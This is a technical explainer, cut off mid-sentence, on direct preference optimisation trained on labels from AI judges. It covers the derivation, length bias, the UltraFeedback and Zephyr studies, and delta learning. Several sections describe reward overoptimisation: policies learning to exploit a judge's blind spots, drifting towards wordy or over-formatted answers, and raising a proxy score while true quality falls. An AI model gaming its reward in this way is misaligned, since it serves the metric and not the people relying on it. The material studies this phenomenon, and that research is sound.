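# AI judges in direct preference training: does the reward model return under another name?

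## How DPO works and where a judge enters it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training shifts the model towards the chosen answers and away from the rejected ones. Developers use DPO late in training, once a model writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

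RLHF needs a reward model, a separate network that gives every answer a numerical score. Much of DPO's appeal is that it doesn't need one, but something still has to decide which answer in each training pair is better. People did this at first. Because they are slow and expensive, many pipelines now use another language model, the judge, instead. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to pick the better answer or score each one, and others fine-tune a model for the job.

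A model that reads an answer and returns a verdict looks much like a reward model, and models trained against a reward model are known to drift towards answers that score well without being good. We therefore need to know whether the judge replaces the reward model that DPO leaves out, and whether it causes the same drift. Part of the answer follows from the algebra of DPO, under assumptions that often fail in practice.

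### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

The model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi$. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. RLHF uses a collection of these pairs to improve the policy in two steps.

First, developers train an explicit reward model $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

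$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 70% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. DPO depends on the fact that only gaps enter this formula, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

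Second comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Classic RLHF needs to hold four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

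### Deriving the loss

For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi_r$ gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add to one. This is optimal because the objective can be written as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$.

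As a recipe this is close to useless, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap. What remains is a probability of preference that involves only the policy and the reference model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with trainable weights, require it to make the recorded choices probable, and the DPO loss follows:

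$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's own loss with one substitution. Where the score $r(x,y)$ stood, there is now

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

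which goes by the name of implicit reward. It is positive for an answer that the policy has become more likely to write than the reference model, and negative for one that it has become less likely to write. Hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is near one when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and near zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

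But the loss constrains only the gap between the two answers. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both answers may lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction, so success on the pairs does not guarantee better writing.

### What the judge puts in

The derivation of DPO allows the labels to come from a person or any other process that takes a prompt and two answers and returns a choice. In one of the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews, using a ready-made sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation of each pair as chosen. They then used the same classifier to measure the result. For a given distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher classifier score than PPO, even in runs where PPO had direct access to that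 score. DPO therefore raised the classifier's score using only its labels, without a reward model in the usual sense.

The general statement is short. Suppose the judge's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with some score $s(x,y)$. Suppose the pairs cover all answers and the policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's probability of preference equals the judge's, which means $\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)$. If that holds for every pair, the implicit reward equals $s$ up to a constant for each prompt, and

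$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Reinforcement learning on $s$ would target exactly this policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the DPO and RLHF objectives share one optimum where the Bradley-Terry model holds. Under these conditions the judge is the reward model. Even a judge that only ever answers "first" or "second" has a score in the relevant sense, because training recovers $s$ from how often each answer wins.

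The score also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from their DPO policy with summaries from a PPO policy. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important information, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters put the figure at 58%. These comparisons were used for evaluation, but they could also have labelled training pairs, in which case rewording the prompt would have changed the reward function.

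### A 70% preference for length

The researchers added the request for concision because GPT-4, under the simpler prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A preference for longer answers beyond any gain in quality is called a length bias. An invented example shows how DPO handles such a bias.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one short and one long, equally good and equally likely under the reference model. The judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. The score gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and at the optimum the odds of the long answer are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. For the values of $\beta$ that Rafailov and colleagues tried in the sentiment experiment, this gives:

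| $\beta$ | Odds of long against short | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | about 23 million to 1 | practically all |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy writes the long answer as often as the judge prefers it. Lower values amplify that preference, and 0.1 is a common setting. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it is small compared with the gain in score. Going from an even split to always writing the long answer adds a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 0.07, but raises the average score by 0.42. This does no harm in the example because the two answers are equally good. If the long answer were slightly worse and the judge still preferred it 70% of the time, the policy would write the worse answer nearly every time.

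These odds are a limit that finite training may not reach. Developers stop after a limited number of passes over the data, and the update from each pair the policy already ranks correctly shrinks as the gap widens. Still, the limit is closer than 4,800 to 1 suggests, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). For a 200-token answer, the required shift of about 8.5 is roughly 0.04 per token. How much answers lengthen in actual runs has to be measured.

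### Where the equivalence fails

The example assumed a judge that varies, picking the long answer on seven calls out of ten for the same pair. Many judges are run with no randomness in their sampling, so they return the same verdict on a given pair every time. The preference probability is then exactly one, which the Bradley-Terry formula can produce only from an infinite score gap, so no finite $s$ fits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

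Sparse data have the same effect even when the judge's labels vary. If the true preference is 80%, three independent labels will all favour the preferred response about half the time. With only one label per pair, every preference in the dataset looks certain.

An explicit reward model reduces this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice it underfits such labels, so its scores stay finite and the final policy stays closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection. Their proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the unbounded log-odds with the preference probability itself, so that the penalty remains effective. Early stopping is a cruder remedy. In this respect, feeding a judge's labels straight into DPO leaves the policy more exposed to the judge's quirks than fitting a reward model to them first.

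Some judges' preferences cannot be reproduced by any set of scores. A judge's preference between two answers can be expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it prefers the first divided by the probability that it prefers the second. Wills and colleagues show that scores exist only if, for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to zero. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 70% probability, each log-odds is about 0.85 and the sum is about 2.5, so no scores for A, B and C can reproduce its preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. A judge that weighs accuracy in one pair and brevity in another could easily produce the same kind of cycle.

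A judge can rank answers consistently and still give preferences that no Bradley-Terry scores fit. If it prefers A to B with 70% probability and B to C with 70% probability, Bradley-Terry requires it to prefer A to C with 84% probability. If it gives 70% for that pair too, the ranking is still A, B, C, but no scores can produce all three probabilities.

DPO returns a policy anyway. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), its optimum exists and is unique as long as sampling covers every answer, but in general it has no closed form. The three-way cycle can be worked out by hand. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, each answer wins half its comparisons overall, and the optimum is the unchanged reference model. If A-against-B pairs are more common than the other two, A gets the highest implicit reward, even though the judge prefers C to A. The mixture of pairs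 has then reversed the judge's preference between A and C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network does not remove this kind of error.

Real policies also cannot represent every distribution. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the policy can express, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. The result can reverse a preference, or even lower the average reward below the base model's, which two-step RLHF cannot do in the same analysis.

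Any real dataset also covers only a tiny share of the possible answers, and the loss does not constrain the probabilities of the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The data hold two labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference policy favours neither, any policy that gives these two answers equal probability minimises the loss. That includes a policy that puts 50% on each, but also one that puts 1% on each and 98% on $y_3$, an answer no judge has seen.

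They then trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and it moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. The same happened with IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also concludes from theory that DPO can extrapolate rewards wrongly to answers outside the dataset when the class of policies is restricted. Some of what a DPO-trained policy does therefore comes from how the network generalises, so a bad answer is not by itself evidence against the judge.

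### Overoptimisation

Even if the conditions roughly hold and training does optimise the policy for the judge's score, that score is only a proxy for quality. Overoptimisation happens when the score from the training signal keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimization carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Later work uses the terms "gold model" and "gold judge" for an evaluator whose judgments an experiment treats as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy,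 either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling (drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score).

The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

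The first coefficient in each describes the early gain and the second the growing loss. Training the proxy on more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and offers a new law that fits its measurements closely.

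All of these experiments optimise against an explicit reward model. The 2023 DPO paper left open whether overoptimisation also happens without one. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a standard dataset of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. Win rates rose with distance from the reference model and then dropped. Where the constraint was loose, the best policy often appeared only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, even though the training used no proxy reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that overoptimisation persists under direct methods, which "change where the proxy appears".

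In the 2024 experiments, people labelled the training data, and GPT-4 was used only for evaluation. So DPO overoptimised even without a judge in the training loop. When a policy trained on a judge's labels gets worse, the judge may therefore be only part of the reason.

### Who labels what, and when

The equivalence result describes the policy that training should end with. It doesn't specify whose answers the judge rates, and this varies a great deal in practice. With offline labels, the judge rates a fixed set of answers before training starts, often ones written by other models, and nobody updates the labels afterwards. The judge's biases can reach the policy only through the preference pairs made from those labels.

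With online feedback, the policy generates new answers during training and the judge labels them as they come. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this at every step. They sample two answers from the current policy, prompt a language model to choose between them, and update the policy with the DPO loss. In iterative DPO, developers instead sample and label a large batch of answers, train on it, and repeat. Either way, if the judge favors a stylistic trick, the policy uses it more and the judge rewards it again. Under RLHF, policies exploit reward models through the same loop.

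The evidence does not show that online feedback makes overoptimisation worse in general. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss (IPO) and settings, so that only the source of the answers differed. On all four datasets, both versions improved and then declined according to a gold preference model, but the online version reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The online labels came from a preference model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to a prompted judge.

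A prompted judge may hold up differently from a reward model. Guo and colleagues note that a reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, then must rate the output of a policy that keeps moving away from that collection. A general-purpose language model has not been trained for the task on such a narrow collection, and developers can change what it rewards by rewriting its instructions. It may still overrate some kinds of answers, which a policy could learn to produce.

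In self-rewarding, the policy judges its own outputs, so each round of training can change the judge too. The derivation above assumed one fixed score $s$. Here the score may change every round, so the equivalence can hold at most within a round.

Whether a judge amounts to a reward model in a particular pipeline therefore depends on three questions that cannot be answered from the algebra.

- **Does the judge define the target of training?** It does if its verdicts are the only labels. Human labels, filters on the data or a modified loss can all take part of that role away from it.
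- **Does the judge rate the policy's own new answers?** If it does, the policy can discover and exploit its errors during training. If it does not, the policy can only inherit biases already present in the fixed pairs.
- **Do the judge's scores part from an independent measure?** A rising score from the judge is what success and overoptimisation have in common. Telling them apart takes human raters, a task with checkable answers, or at least a different and stronger judge. The independence has to be real, because a second model that shares the first one's taste for long answers will report steady progress in both cases.

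## UltraFeedback and Zephyr: a fixed dataset labelled by GPT-4

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 256,000 answers scored by GPT-4. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned those scores into preference pairs and used them to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, with DPO. GPT-4 had scored the answers before training began, so it could affect Zephyr only through a fixed set of labels.

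### How GPT-4 scored the answers

Cui and colleagues wanted more preference data, on more subjects, than human labellers could supply. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users had posted. They also included every question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and ChatGPT down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. To vary the answers further, it added a short principle, such as admitting uncertainty, to each model's instructions. If the good answers all came from one family of models, a model trained on the data could learn that family's style instead of the quality of its answers. The pool therefore included several sizes of model from the same family, so that each style would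 appear in both good and bad answers.

GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, along with a description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for each score. In a separate request, it critiqued each answer individually and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

To check the quality of the labels, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, since ties were allowed. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 was about as good a stand-in for one student as another student would have been, though that is not a high standard given how often the students disagreed. It agreed with their majority vote more often,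 68.6% of the time.

But GPT-4 made more errors on some kinds of task than on others. When Cui and colleagues had it compare a model they had trained with a rival, it gave their model fewer ties and more losses on coding, maths and logic than human judges did. An expert who worked out the correct answers reached verdicts close to those of the human judges.

The same scores also trained an explicit reward model, UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues used for ordinary reinforcement learning. UltraRM's loss for a pair is

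$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two answers' scores in the data, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A clear win in GPT-4's scores thus demands a wider gap in reward than a narrow one. Zephyr's training has no such term.

### From four scores to one update

Cui and colleagues print one prompt in full. A user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 scores four answers for instruction-following:

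| Model that wrote the answer | Approximate length in words | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 4 |
| UltraLM-13B | 190 | 5 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 285 | 5 |

GPT-4 marked down the two shorter answers, including its own, for lack of detail. One of the two answers with full marks recommends taking the pill in the morning or early afternoon because the body makes more vitamin D from sunlight at those hours, but that has no bearing on when to take a pill. GPT-4 scored truthfulness separately. A single prompt can't establish a length bias, but it shows what a one-point difference may consist of.

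Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four aspect scores for each answer. They used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

Suppose that the Llama answer had the highest average here and that the random draw fell on GPT-4's answer. The training pair is then the long answer over the shorter one. The reference model and the policy each compute the log-probability of both texts. On the very first step the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted chance that the Llama answer wins is 50%, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the weight on the pair is one half. At Zephyr's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the pair pushes the weights in the direction

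$$0.05\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

and the optimiser averages this with the push from 31 other pairs before it takes a small step. The push covers every token of both texts. It favours the Llama answer's advice to take the pill with a fatty meal, but also its cheerful greeting and its two separate reminders to consult a doctor. The label carries no information about which of these earned the win. It doesn't carry the margin either, since an answer that beat its rival by 5 to 1 would have produced the same label as one that won by 5 to 4.

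Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has dropped by 10 from its value under the reference model, and that of the rejected answer has dropped by 30. The implicit rewards are then $-1$ and $-3$, the loss is down to 0.13, and the pair's weight is 0.12, a quarter of what it was. The loss has improved even though the policy has become less likely to write either answer.

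Turning scores into pairs assumes that the answer with the higher score would also win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and direct rankings of the same pair disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. UltraFeedback's side-by-side scoring may reduce this disagreement, but asking GPT-4 differently could still have produced a noticeably different dataset.

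### What Zephyr gained

Zephyr started from Mistral-7B, an open base model. Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ran DPO for three passes over the UltraFeedback pairs. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained with human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99.

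Tunstall and colleagues compared four versions of the model on AlpacaEval to find out which steps mattered. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training applied to Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on the GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
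| The same GPT-3.5 dialogues, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Imitating the winning answers made the model worse, while training on the contrast between winning and losing answers improved it on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the single pass of DPO added 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which is no evidence of a gain.

GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour wordy answers and models distilled from it (a form of self-preference). The benchmark gains therefore show that the policy moved towards what GPT-4 scores highly, but not how much of that movement was an improvement. Zephyr also did well on multiple-choice tests that need no judge, but one of these was TruthfulQA, whose questions are among UltraFeedback's prompts. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with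 only three other test sets and advised users to check their own.

After one pass over the data, the policy ranked every training pair correctly, a sign of strong overfitting. Yet it scored best on the GPT-4-graded benchmarks after three passes, so any damage from the extra passes didn't show up in those grades.

### What freezing the labels changes

Training on UltraFeedback gives a policy no feedback on its own outputs, so the policy can't find GPT-4's errors by trial and error, as it could with online feedback.

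The policy still learns any consistent pattern in the labels. GPT-4's errors roughly cancel over tens of thousands of pairs if they favour short answers as often as long ones. But if GPT-4 prefers longer answers more often than their quality justifies, length predicts the label, and DPO raises the probability of long answers along with that of accurate ones.

The policy can also go far beyond the labelled answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with bold section headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already averaged 5.9 headings per answer, with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. After training, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it averaged 1.1. With three headings in both answers, it stayed close to its original average,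 at 6.1. SFT on the three-heading answers alone reduced the average to 4.4.

Geng and colleagues had defined quality as the number of headings, so 81 headings counted as a success in their experiment. A judge that preferred three headings to two because the answer is slightly easier to skim would produce the same labels and the same policy. That judge would probably reject an answer with 81 headings, but with frozen labels it never sees one. Freezing the labels therefore protects against the policy's search for the judge's blind spots. It also prevents the judge from correcting a policy that has taken a reasonable preference much too far.

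The experiment is extreme in that the heading count predicted the label perfectly. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, any one feature predicts the label only partly and competes with many others.

### Would imitating GPT-4 have worked as well?

Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5's demonstrations and then from GPT-4's labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued that this mismatch between the two teacher models accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain from AI preferences.

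The study compared ways of training several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, on about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. In the feedback pipeline, a base model was first fine-tuned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. This step used only 10% because adding more demonstrations had brought little further improvement. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and one from the fine-tuned model, which was then trained on these choices with DPO. The comparison models were trained with SFT alone on all the prompts, using answers from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

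Compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, the feedback pipeline raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than ten percentage points for most base models. For Mistral-7B, DPO added 14.4 points to the SFT checkpoint it started from. Earlier work had not compared the pipeline with SFT on GPT-4's answers, which matched or beat it for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and labelled the pairs, the DPO stage added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude.

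GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and graded the final answers with the same prompt template, which favoured the policy trained directly on its preferences. That policy still did no better than one that had only imitated GPT-4's writing. DPO on fixed labels was surprisingly weak here at optimising for the judge's preferences.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 answers from the teacher. The other learns a reward from 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons between the student's own answers, and then moves to the optimal policy for that reward with $\beta = 0.1$. This second policy improves on the student but stays well below the imitating policy, because the comparisons rarely include an excellent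 answer. A lower $\beta$ should help in theory, but the policy then exploits errors in the learned reward. If the student's samples reached above the 80th percentile, learning from comparisons could beat imitation.

They also suspect that some base models respond poorly to feedback regardless of the data. Llama-7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 47.6% on pairs made for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B reached 71.1% on its own pairs and 68.5% on Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, so the limit seems to come mostly from the model being trained.

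In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues train an explicit reward model on the same GPT-4 labels and use it to train Mistral-7B with PPO. The reward model ranked 84% of held-out pairs correctly, but PPO gained at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They attribute the shortfall to their limited computing budget, so the result doesn't show that reward models are generally worse.

Other results limit how far this argument applies. In Zephyr's own comparison, SFT on the top-ranked answers hurt performance, while DPO on the same data helped. This wasn't a test of imitating GPT-4, however, because the answers came from 17 models of very uneven strength. Geng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose demonstrations already included writing by people and by GPT-4o. DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o raised its average over 11 benchmarks from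 57.2 to 63.0, although the argument above implies that preference training should have added little. In another of their comparisons, DPO with chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model produced a larger gain than SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a shared preference for a certain style is a less likely explanation.

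Sharma and colleagues are probably right about the recipes of 2023, in which a strong labeller made up for weak demonstrations. The labels in those recipes mainly passed on GPT-4's competence, and copying its answers did so more directly. A model that copies GPT-4's text also picks up its biases, such as wordiness, but it should drift less than a policy that follows a reward. Imitation does little to push a model beyond its teacher, while a reward can keep pushing a policy further, as it did with the one that produced 81 headings.

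### Tulu 3 and the cost of a judge

*Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reuses the UltraFeedback procedure with newer answering models and with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the judge. The judge still rates four answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects. Unlike in UltraFeedback, some of the answers come from the fine-tuned Tulu model itself, which the developers call on-policy data. The labels are still offline because the sampling stops before DPO begins.

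Newer pairs seem to help. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same small model, OLMo-2-1B-SFT, on several open datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 38.1 before this training, 41.8 after training on UltraFeedback, 43.6 after training on Tulu's pairs, and 44.3 after training on a curated mixture of about 190,000 pairs.

Tulu 3's labels cover 271,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's annotations cost about $10,000. They then asked whether the judge was needed.

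### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

Their recipe keeps Tulu 3's prompts and starting model. For every prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B writes the chosen answer and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B writes the rejected one. No model or person compares the two answers. The method relies on the larger model being better on average, and on DPO being able to learn from the difference (the "delta") even when both answers are mediocre.

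Training on these pairs gave an average of 63.4 over the 11 benchmarks, against 63.0 with Tulu 3's pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 57.5, about the same as the policy before DPO. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2 instead.

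When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, preferring the larger model's answer. Training on these labels gave an average score of 62.9, which was no overall improvement on the size rule. The score was better on TruthfulQA and slightly worse on maths.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen model sizes, and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers. Performance rose with the quality gap between the paired models' answers up to about 0.55 points on a 5-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse than no DPO. The probabilities of both answers fell in those runs, and the researchers suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were better than its own.

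They prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple classifier described by a single vector. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student point towards the correct vector, with 1 for perfect alignment. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. The central condition for improvement is

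$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$$

where $e_0$ is the student's own error and $e_\Delta$ the error left in the difference between the teachers. The left side is the useful signal, and it is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The right side is large only if the leftover error points the same way as the student's. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this seldom happens.

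The method does without a judge, but it doesn't do without a reward, as a short calculation makes clear. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the larger model's probability of an answer and $q(y\mid x)$ for the smaller model's. Given two answers, one from each, the odds that $y_1$ is the larger model's are

$$\frac{p(y_1\mid x)\,q(y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)\,q(y_1\mid x)}$$

This is precisely a Bradley-Terry model with the score $s(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$. Under the ideal conditions set out earlier, plain DPO therefore ends at

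$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so an answer that the larger model is twice as likely to write gains a factor of 1,024. The policy is rewarded for anything that makes a text more typical of the larger model, which may be sound reasoning or frequent use of bullet points. A set of labels can therefore define a reward algebraically even if no human or machine has evaluated any of the answers.

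Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, think this is where the method breaks down. Take any surface feature, such as bullet points, and suppose the larger model uses it in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both answers have it or neither does, is right with probability

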